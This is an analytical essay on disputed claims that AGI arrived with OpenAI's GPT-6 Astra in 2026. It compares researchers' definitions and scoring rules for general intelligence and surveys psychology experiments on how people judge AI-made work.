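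Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a different position from Brockman. Days before the launch, he reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). In an earlier podcast, quoted by Windows Central, he said "we never defined that" and proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which he suggested a system would reach if it could do a better job than a person as US president or head of a major company. If "we" meant OpenAI, he was wrong, because its charter had contained a definition for years. His proposal would also let the company count AGI as achieved without showing that it had met that definition.

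Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, had declared AGI twice by then. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed to him that an AI would count as AGI if it could build and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. Huang told him, "I think we've achieved AGI", but then seemed to retreat slightly, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* (Field, 2026). Intelligibberish's *AI News* (2026), a daily news digest, reports that Huang didn't think the company had to last, so an AI would still qualify if it built a popular app, earned a billion dollars and then went out of business.

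This is the clearest example of a low bar. One successful app shows that a system can do well in one environment, perhaps once and perhaps by luck. That success would add very little to the system's score under Legg and Hutter's formula, and Gubrud would have asked what else it could do. The sum involved is also a hundredth of the one in OpenAI's reported contract, although that contract referred to profits.

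Huang's second declaration, on 6 September, had no qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, congratulating OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, who had called the Texas town where OpenAI trained the model "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built the data centre used for the training. Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used and the 400,000 that would follow. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February.

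### The AGI Society's comparison

Four days later the AGI Society, a research association, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web says that Brockman did use a definition, OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. But the outlet's own account of the launch gives that definition in the journalist's words, next to the quotation from Brockman. So the AGI Society is probably right, at least about the remarks that outlets quoted.

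Because the two men had given no standard, the AGI Society compared Astra with standards that researchers had proposed. These included the imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, and the Lovelace test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't explain. Another, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, measures how well an agent adapts across many automatically generated environments, so it comes closest to what Legg and Hutter had in mind.

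The AGI Society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It found evidence that Astra had several of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra for some of the others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

It also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and check it. Someone who credits Astra with the proof is treating all the company's models as one system. Generality is supposed to belong to a single system, so this lowers the bar in a way that is easy to miss.

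### What a financial interest shows

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and that the post was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The first complaint is correct, and it would be equally strong if Huang owned no shares. The Next Web gives the obvious reply to the second when it says "None of that makes the claim false" after listing Nvidia's and Crusoe's interests.

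Huang's claim that AGI has arrived may be true even if he had a financial interest in making it. But if he would have made it whether or not AGI had arrived, it should make us think AGI's arrival neither more nor less likely. Financial interests have also discouraged declaring AGI, since Microsoft stood to lose from such a finding until April 2026.

People who sell neither models nor chips have made similar claims. Chen and colleagues, who work at a university, published their argument seven months before Astra's release, with a definition that critics could examine. In their view, AGI had arrived before Brockman and Huang said so. Forrester, a consultancy, also agrees that AGI has arrived. It sells advice to businesses and so isn't entirely disinterested, but it doesn't seem to have relied on Huang's word, since it thought his claim "sounded more like marketing than measurement". It also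 accused Marcus of moving the goalposts outwards by turning to a list of ten tasks that, in its opinion, partly describe superintelligence.

Other evidence suggests that the bar has risen. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. Agüera y Arcas told him that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The definition in Goertzel's 2007 book, at least as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires neither superhuman ability nor creativity. Goertzel, who helped give the field its name, may therefore expect more of AGI now than he did in 2007.

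Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, set a demanding standard even though they wrote for Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI and has a stake in how AGI is judged. They propose using unpublished tasks and independent checks to test systems on ten abilities, including learning, memory, attention and social understanding. They would compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system that scored below the median person on even one ability would have a significant weakness. But they don't say which scores would amount to AGI, and they write that even a system that beat 99% of people on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

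## The case that human-level generality was never a fixed target

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that no single moment of AGI had arrived because people have their own definitions. He may have an interest in saying so, but researchers outside the company have made the same point. If people define AGI differently from the start, each new system will meet some definitions and not others, and it will look as if somebody has moved the goalposts.

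Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and under what conditions. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against six positions on what AGI means. The claim holds if AGI means performance on tasks, but fails if it means reaching a high level on a scale of capability, having a full set of human mental abilities or learning efficiently. If AGI means doing paid work, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers. The sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts altogether. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally matters less than how much the answer varies between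 positions.

### Which people

Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "human" in a company's definition could mean the best person at a task, a person picked at random, an average person or the whole of humanity. These standards can differ widely. Most adults can't translate a sentence of Hungarian into English, so a program that gets half of its sentences right easily beats the median adult, but it would do much worse than a professional translator. Humanity as a whole can translate between every pair of languages, which no single person can do.

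*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard, meaning the abilities such people often have, not their combined knowledge. Well-educated adults are probably harder to beat than the people in Burnell and colleagues' sample, who need only have finished secondary school.

Even after choosing a group, we have to decide how much of it a system must match. Burnell and colleagues count a score below the median on any of their ten abilities as a significant weakness. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which would raise that number. But even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would score above the median on all ten.

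So most people have a significant weakness by this measure. Burnell and colleagues don't require AGI to have no such weakness. If anyone did, Chen and colleagues could fairly object, since they ask whether we would demand the same of a person. A minimum at the fifth percentile might work better, because it would rule out a machine that lacks something nearly everyone has, without failing most people.

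### Which tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system "general" means nothing until we specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. One of the paper's measures of generality is an average:

G<sub>μ</sub>(A; B) = E<sub>τ∼μ</sub>[Π(τ, A; B)]

- A is the system.
- τ is one task, and μ is the mix of tasks, meaning how likely each task is to come up.
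- B is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools.
- Π(τ, A; B) is the system's score on task τ within that budget.
- E means the average over tasks drawn from the mix.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 at writing and 0.4 at planning a household's week, while a person scores 0.7 at both. If writing makes up 80% of the tasks, the system averages 0.8, which is higher than the person's score. If writing makes up half, the system averages 0.65, which is lower.

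Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn a finding of AGI. But if the test is an average of scores from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can move that average by at most 0.01, so a change that small can only overturn the finding for a system already within 0.01 of the pass mark.

Companies' definitions cover very different ranges of tasks. In the definitions that Fletcher and Khan compare, Microsoft refers to "all tasks", Google to "most cognitive tasks" and OpenAI to most economically valuable work. Cooking dinner for a family would count under Microsoft's definition, might not count as cognitive under Google's, and would probably count under OpenAI's only if the cook were paid. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*,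 discuss a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A system with every ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' list could still fail Wozniak's test because it has no way to handle objects.

People who share a definition can also disagree about whether a system meets it. In early 2026, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported that the policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. The newsletter's author and many others who worry about AI risk disagreed. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition could refer to most jobs, most wages or most of the tasks that people do at a computer.

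Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is surprising, since machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Even for a single target, asking the question differently shifted the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

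### With which tools, and in how much time

An LLM that plays chess badly could download a chess program and beat the world champion. Whether this makes the LLM good at chess depends on whether we count the program as part of it.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that people will use the system with its tools anyway. But they admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Including tools can also spoil a test. If a system searches the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its searching instead. At a minimum, they would give the human participants the same tools. A person with the chess program could also beat the champion, so the LLM's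 win would no longer show that it was better than people.

Time limits raise a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of theirs because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would still measure it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. A short limit probably favours LLMs, which write much faster than people, while a limit of several months could favour people, who get better at a job as they do it.

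### How strengths offset weaknesses

LLMs beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. So even people who agree on which humans to compare them with, which tasks to use and under what conditions still need a rule for combining the results. Suppose the median person scores 100 on each of five abilities, and a system scores 180, 150, 140, 120 and 20.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Compared with the median person |
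|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by five | 122 | Above |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the fifth root | About 98 | Just below |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 20 | Far below |

With the arithmetic mean, 80 extra points in one ability make up for 80 missing points in another. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. With the minimum, a high score in one ability can't make up for a low score in another.

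The geometric mean is close enough to 100 here that small choices decide the result. Raising the weakest score from 20 to 23 would bring the mean just above 100. Splitting the strongest ability into two, each with a score of 180, would raise it to about 109 without changing what the system can do.

The best rule depends on how the result will be used. A company that uses the system as one member of a team might reasonably look at the arithmetic mean, because a colleague can cover for the weak ability. Someone who wants the system to run a shop alone should look at the minimum.

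#### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the term AGI acts as "a constantly moving goalpost", and they try to give it a fixed definition. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total score of 100% means AGI.

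| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's scores were uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. We can't tell from these scores how GPT-6 Astra would do.

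Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to favour breadth, but the choice of list also affects the result. They count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the total. Burnell and colleagues divide abilities differently, and neither list is obviously wrong. They put memory in one category but have separate categories for attention, learning and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

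Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points, because strong abilities can then hide a complete failure elsewhere. Fourati uses a formula that includes all three rules in the example above:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores on the n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which would be about 64 for the system in the example, and as p falls without limit it gives the minimum. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, whereas GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58% in the version of the scores Fourati used.

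Part of that result depends on how Fourati treats a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16% for GPT-5. With the scores in the table, replacing the zero with 1% instead would give about 39%.

Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% and 18% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are different quantities and could be close by chance.

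The dispute matters less for deciding whether a system is AGI than for deciding how close it is. Hendrycks and colleagues cap each ability at ten points, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for missing memory. A system that stored no memories could get at most 90%. They require 100%, which only a system with full marks on all ten abilities can reach, by their rule or by Fourati's. In the five-ability example, capping every score at 100 would lower the arithmetic mean from 122 to 84, and all three rules would then put the system below the median person.

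Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. They propose reporting the percentage of the human sample that the system beats on each ability. Their paper illustrates this with three hypothetical systems and gives no results for real ones. This profile preserves more information than a single number, but anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer still has to choose a rule for getting one from the profile.

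### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to calling human intelligence "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast in December 2025 that people are highly specialised and that our generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck" because a person doesn't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves as a computer does.

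LeCun develops the argument with Goldfeder and colleagues. They say people seem general because we judge generality by the tasks we can do, and evolution equipped us for only some tasks. Magnus Carlsen, widely thought to be the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that are not especially hard to write play much better. We find walking easy and chess hard, although walking is the harder problem for a machine. Bats find their way by echo, which people can't do nearly as well.

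Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, because it is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation given enough time and memory. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

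Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer, because the argument about Turing machines would also apply to a home computer from the 1980s, which could run any program with enough time and memory but which nobody would call generally intelligent. Generality depends on how much a system can learn with the resources it has.

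Hassabis's point about invention is harder to answer. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks we evolved to handle. Aircraft design isn't obviously in that range, unless we define it broadly enough to include whatever people have managed to learn. Human generality may therefore be a matter of what people can learn to do rather than what any one person can already do.

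Goldfeder and colleagues agree that learning matters more. They sort definitions of AGI into eight possible targets, by whether a system must be able to do tasks or learn to do them, and by whether those tasks include everything, everything important, everything people can do, or everything important that people can do. The difference between doing and learning can reverse a comparison. A system that already knows a company's software will outperform a new employee on her first day, but if the company changes its software and the system can't learn the replacement, she will soon be ahead, and Chollet's definition of intelligence would favour her.

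Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. This goal is clearer in some ways, but it has hidden assumptions. "Exceed humans" doesn't specify which humans, and they say they have not yet precisely defined which tasks are useful. To measure learning speed, somebody also has to choose what the system should learn. The bar is also higher than in most definitions of AGI, because a system would have to be able to surpass people at everything they can do.

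### A milestone or a direction

AGI may not be a milestone. Nobody who watched the first nuclear test in July 1945 needed a definition to know that the bomb had worked, and it helped to end a war within weeks. By contrast, a system could meet somebody's definition of AGI without any noticeable change that day. Businesses would still have to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments would have to decide what to allow. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect, but they define it by what a system can do, and the effects might take decades. If so, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives people little reason to act differently, and we might only be able to tell afterwards which system mattered.

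But we can still know which way to go when the destination is vague. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London can head south without knowing exactly where London begins, and she needs a more exact address only when she gets close.

In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner similarly describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When researchers began using the term in the early 2000s, each AI program did one thing, such as filtering spam, and "AGI" was a useful name for something much more capable. Its exact meaning mattered little, because existing systems were far from meeting any of the definitions. It might never have mattered if AI had progressed evenly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, since a system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI became superhuman at some things while staying poor at others. Toner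 thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some definitions of AGI but falling well short of others.

She suggests naming specifically what one means, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips. Any of these might change the world a great deal, so there may still be milestones ahead even if "AGI" doesn't name one.

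### What vagueness excuses

If a basketball coach says she wants tall players, two assistants can honestly disagree about someone who is 188 cm, but not about someone who is 150 cm. If she asked for players who are "at least 190 cm", she can't turn away someone who is 193 cm by arguing that "tall" is vague. She can still admit that 190 was the wrong number, but then she has changed her standard and should explain why.

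According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, said that if someone had shown him today's models seven years ago, he would probably have called them AGI. But he now thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. He may have raised his standard, or he may always have expected AGI to learn from experience and never mentioned it because he didn't imagine a machine could do so much without it. Unless he wrote down a standard at the time, it is hard to tell which.

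Hofstadter's prediction about chess was precise enough that he could not blame the vagueness of "intelligence" when he abandoned the prediction. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is less precise because it leaves "most" work undefined, but the company still can't apply it to whatever system it likes.

Vagueness doesn't explain all the disagreement, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that people with similar training who worked in the same organisations and looked at the same data often reached very different conclusions about when AGI would arrive, even when they used the same definition. They must also disagree about how fast AI will improve or what the evidence shows.

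Hendrycks and colleagues have less room than most to change their standard for AGI. They say that their definition is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and that testers can use the best evaluations available at the time. If a system appears to score 100%, they could still argue that the questions were too easy or that the answers had leaked into its training data. But if one of them accepted the score and then said that AGI also requires a body, or goals of its own, that would be a change of standard, and the vagueness of the term would not justify it.

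## What experiments show about motivated judgement

Turing suspected that critics of thinking machines wanted to go on believing in human superiority. Tesler thought that people who define humanity by its intelligence will deny that anything else is intelligent. Neither tested his idea. Psychologists have since run experiments on tens of thousands of people to test how their judgements change when they read about AI, or when they hear that a machine made what they are judging.

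### What the evidence would have to show

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. To show that it moves the goalposts, researchers would have to show that a machine's success caused people to change their standard, and that new information about the test doesn't explain the change. The second condition is harder to show because a machine's success is itself information about the test. For example, someone who learns that a program passed a law exam by matching phrases has good reason to trust the exam less, because matching phrases is enough to pass it.

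Researchers could test for motivated judgement by giving everyone the same information about an exam and varying only what they stand to lose. Suppose they tell a thousand law clerks that a program passed the exam and how it did so. They also tell half the clerks that the program will be sold to firms like theirs, and the other half that it will be sold only abroad. If the first half think less of the exam than the second, the threat to their jobs is the most likely reason.

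### Human nature after an article about AI

The psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023), who worked together at Stanford, became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that people seemed defensive to them about the news and kept bringing up what AI could not yet do. According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by contrast with groups they don't belong to. Santoro and Monin wondered whether AI had become such a group, so that people would start to define humanity by whatever AI still lacked.

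Researchers ran five studies with 5,111 participants. First they listed twenty human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans as more capable on all twenty, but the gap was small for ten of them and large for the other ten.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Shared with AI | Logic, language, communication, memory, calculation, following rules, making forecasts, face recognition, hearing sounds, telling hot from cold |
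| Distinctive to humans | Personality, beliefs, desires, relationships, love, happiness, humour, morality, spirituality, culture |

About 800 people took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who had read about trees did.

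Santoro and Monin considered two other explanations. People might react this way whenever they think of anything non-human in human terms, or participants might guess what the researchers hope to find and oblige them, which psychologists call a demand effect. Santoro and Monin examined each explanation in a separate study and concluded that news of AI was still changing the ratings. But they tested only whether demand was the sole cause, so it may have contributed. In the last study, they only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the ratings rose again.

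Monin called the rise a "bump" when describing it to Simmons. A reliable result can still be small, because an experiment with 400 people in each group will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

Santoro and Monin named their result the AI Effect, but it isn't quite what Tesler described. They had predicted that people would also play down the shared attributes, like someone who decides that chess never needed intelligence. But participants "didn't say logic is less central to human nature", as Santoro put it. Logic declined only relative to the distinctive attributes, which rose while it stayed the same. Critics can also raise a standard by adding a requirement without dropping any. Still, the most familiar version of the complaint is that people devalue whatever machines can do, and these participants did not.

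The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can come to think that love matters more to human life without thinking that a machine must love to be intelligent. Some of the critics Turing answered did make that inference, but these participants were not asked to do so.

The experiments don't establish a motive, either. An article about AI may simply remind people of how they differ from it, without making them feel threatened. The last study, in which a mention of AI was enough to produce the effect, fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a threatened identity. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin add that they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

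A smaller study produced a result that is harder to explain as self-defence. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked 133 people about the mind before and after showing them ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. According to *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a summary by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, participants then rated their own minds as more able to act and feel, but rated the human mind as less unique. People determined to protect human distinctiveness should not have lowered the second rating. This isn't strong evidence, because people's answers can change when they answer the same questions twice. It is also compatible with the larger studies, since someone can admit that fewer things set people apart and care more about the ones that remain.

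### Judging art after seeing what AI can make

The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* is closer to the dispute, because it measures which criteria people use to judge work. It first compares discussions in Reddit's art forums and reviews on the art website Artnet from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, writers gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to those that do. The timing is weak evidence about the cause, because programs that generate pictures from text also reached the public in 2022 and would have worried artists more than a chatbot did.

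In the preprint's experiment, some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others saw only human-made sculptures. When judging the human-made work, those who had seen the AI-made sculpture first put more weight on criteria less applicable to AI than the other group did. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

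So exposure to a machine's work can change the standard people apply to human work, but participants may have had a good reason to change it. Once machines could make lace, even stitches were no longer a sign of a skilled lacemaker, and buyers looking for one had to judge by something else. A person who has just seen a machine produce a competent sculpture might likewise decide that she can learn less about a sculptor from competence than she used to. But she would also change the same criteria in the same direction if she were looking for a reason to prefer people.

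### The same work under another label

Other researchers keep the work the same and change only what they tell people about its origin. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes sixteen such experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with 27,491 participants. In most of them, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that a machine wrote it and others that a person did. Across the experiments, people rated the writing lower when they believed it came from a machine.

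Raj and colleagues tried many ways to remove this penalty, but none worked reliably. They varied the point of view, the emotional tone and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge the writing as art and others to judge its objective quality. They gave the AI a name and a gender. They also described the writer as a person using AI, and replaced ChatGPT's stories with prizewinning ones by human authors.

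Two of their results count against the idea that readers were defending themselves. Some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, which should make a threatened person judge more harshly, but the penalty didn't reliably change. In two experiments, the researchers also measured how much participants felt that AI threatened their identity, and this feeling did not account for the penalty. Perceived authenticity accounted for it most consistently, as people found the writing less authentic when they thought a machine had produced it.

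*Defending humankind* (2023) makes a stronger case for a motive. Millet and colleagues ran experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when its label said that AI had made it. These differences were larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. The researchers take this as a sign that people mark down AI art to protect a shaken view of the world. But somebody who sincerely believes that machines can't be creative will conclude that a machine's picture isn't creative, whether or not the thought upsets them.

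Magni, Park and Chao (2023), in *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers*, ran four experiments with 2,039 participants and found the penalty for work labelled AI-made in only two. The table gives the difference in rated creativity between work labelled human-made and work labelled AI-made, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| What people judged | Participants | Penalty for the AI label (d) |
|---|---|---|
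| Paintings in an Australian Aboriginal style | 131 students | 0.26 |
| Supermarket advertising posters | 303 adults | 0.03 |
| Ideas for new businesses | 802 adults | −0.01 |
| Paintings in an Australian Aboriginal style | 808 adults | 0.54 |

If ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.54 would put the average rating for "human-made" work above about 71% of the ratings for "AI-made" work. A difference of 0.03 would put it above about 51%, which is almost no penalty.

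Origin plausibly matters more for an Aboriginal painting than for a supermarket poster. In the first experiment, authenticity was one of the three items in the creativity score, so the lower scores for paintings attributed to AI may simply reflect people's answers about authenticity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last experiment left authenticity out of the score and found a larger penalty. Participants also thought that AI had put in less effort than a person, even for the posters and business ideas, which they didn't mark down overall. When Magni and colleagues told people how long each painting had taken, the slower ones scored slightly higher. Yet a painting supposedly done quickly by a person still scored higher than one supposedly done slowly by AI.

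These experiments reveal a double standard, at least for art and creative writing, but a double standard can stay the same for years. A judge might have taken half a point off a clumsy poem in 2020 because a machine wrote it, and might take the same half point off a good one today. Machines would always have had to write better than people to get the same mark from her. To show that she had moved the goalposts, we would need evidence that she took off less when machines wrote badly, or that she stopped caring about rhyme once machines could manage it. We can't get that evidence from an experiment that varies only the label. Raj told Dolan that the penalty had lasted through roughly two years of data collection, which sounds more like a constant bias than a changing standard.

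Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, studied how people judge reasoning, which is closer to what people dispute in debates about AGI. About 130 people scored the logic of two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by AI and one by a person. Around nine in ten could tell which was the AI's. More participants scored the AI's text lower than scored it higher, and they tended to praise everything about the text they preferred and find fault with everything in the other. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing opinions of AI influenced their scores. But scoring the texts could also have influenced those opinions, because participants in this part of the study gave both in the same session. The AI's text may also have been the worse argument, since everyone read the same pair and the AI's text cited studies that did not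 exist.

### Mistakes in the machine's favour

People also make the opposite mistake, called the ELIZA effect, of seeing a mind in programs as simple as Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA. It searched for a keyword in what the user typed and used a stored pattern to turn the sentence into a reply, so "I am unhappy" might produce a question about how long the user had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary had watched him build the program for months and knew what it was, but after exchanging a few messages with it, she asked him to leave the room so she could have privacy.

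As chatbots have become much better, people have had more reason to make the mistake of attributing minds to machines, if it is still a mistake. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) notes that at least some users perceive consciousness in AI, whether or not it is there. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill find that people attribute a humanlike mind to virtual assistants and robots that show social and emotional abilities, and that this affects how they see other people. Kim and McGill call this assimilation, because people come to see humans and machines as more alike. Santoro and Monin's participants instead stressed the differences between the two.

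Descriptions can raise people's opinion of a machine as well as lower it. Pat Pataranutaporn's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* describes an experiment in which everyone talked to the same chatbot, but some had been told that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. The right description could make the chatbot seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. In an experiment by Kloft and colleagues, people did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them, even when the AI had been described unflatteringly.

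Tully, Longoni and Appel tested people's factual knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less were generally more willing to use it (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*). Most people they asked expected the opposite, as did all 36 executives they surveyed at an insurance company. People who knew less were more likely to find AI magical and feel awe at it when it did something that seemed to need a human quality, such as judging whether a joke is funny. For tasks that didn't seem to need one, people who knew more were keener to use AI.

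Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable than people who knew less did, but were less enchanted by it. Turing remarked that someone who finds out the rules behind a machine's behaviour may no longer see intelligence in it. Tully and colleagues' results suggest that understanding how a machine works can make it seem less magical without lowering anyone's estimate of what it can do. So an engineer who says that a chatbot is "just" predicting words may be reporting that it no longer amazes her, and we shouldn't assume that she thinks it is less capable.

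### Whether researchers do the same

Most of these experiments used students or online survey takers. The public debate about AGI depends more on researchers, philosophers and executives, who could be better or worse judges than these participants. They know more about how tests work, so they have less need to rely on who produced an answer. But many of them have published predictions that a machine's success would prove wrong, and they are better than most people at finding fault with an experiment whose result they dislike.

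The Artnet reviews in *Moving the Goal Posts* show that the shift in criteria was not confined to amateurs on Reddit. In Cun and colleagues' experiment, the human text beat the AI's by 0.32 points in a group that had some instruction in logical reasoning before scoring, and by 0.64 in the other group. The instructed group scored the human text lower, while the AI text's score was about the same in both groups. Some training in how to assess an argument may therefore reduce a double standard, though it doesn't make students experts on AI.

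Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that AI researchers are prone to see signs of AGI that aren't there. They attribute this to commercial pressure, machines designed to seem human and people's habit of looking for evidence that they are right. They support this argument with general findings from social science and did not test AI researchers.

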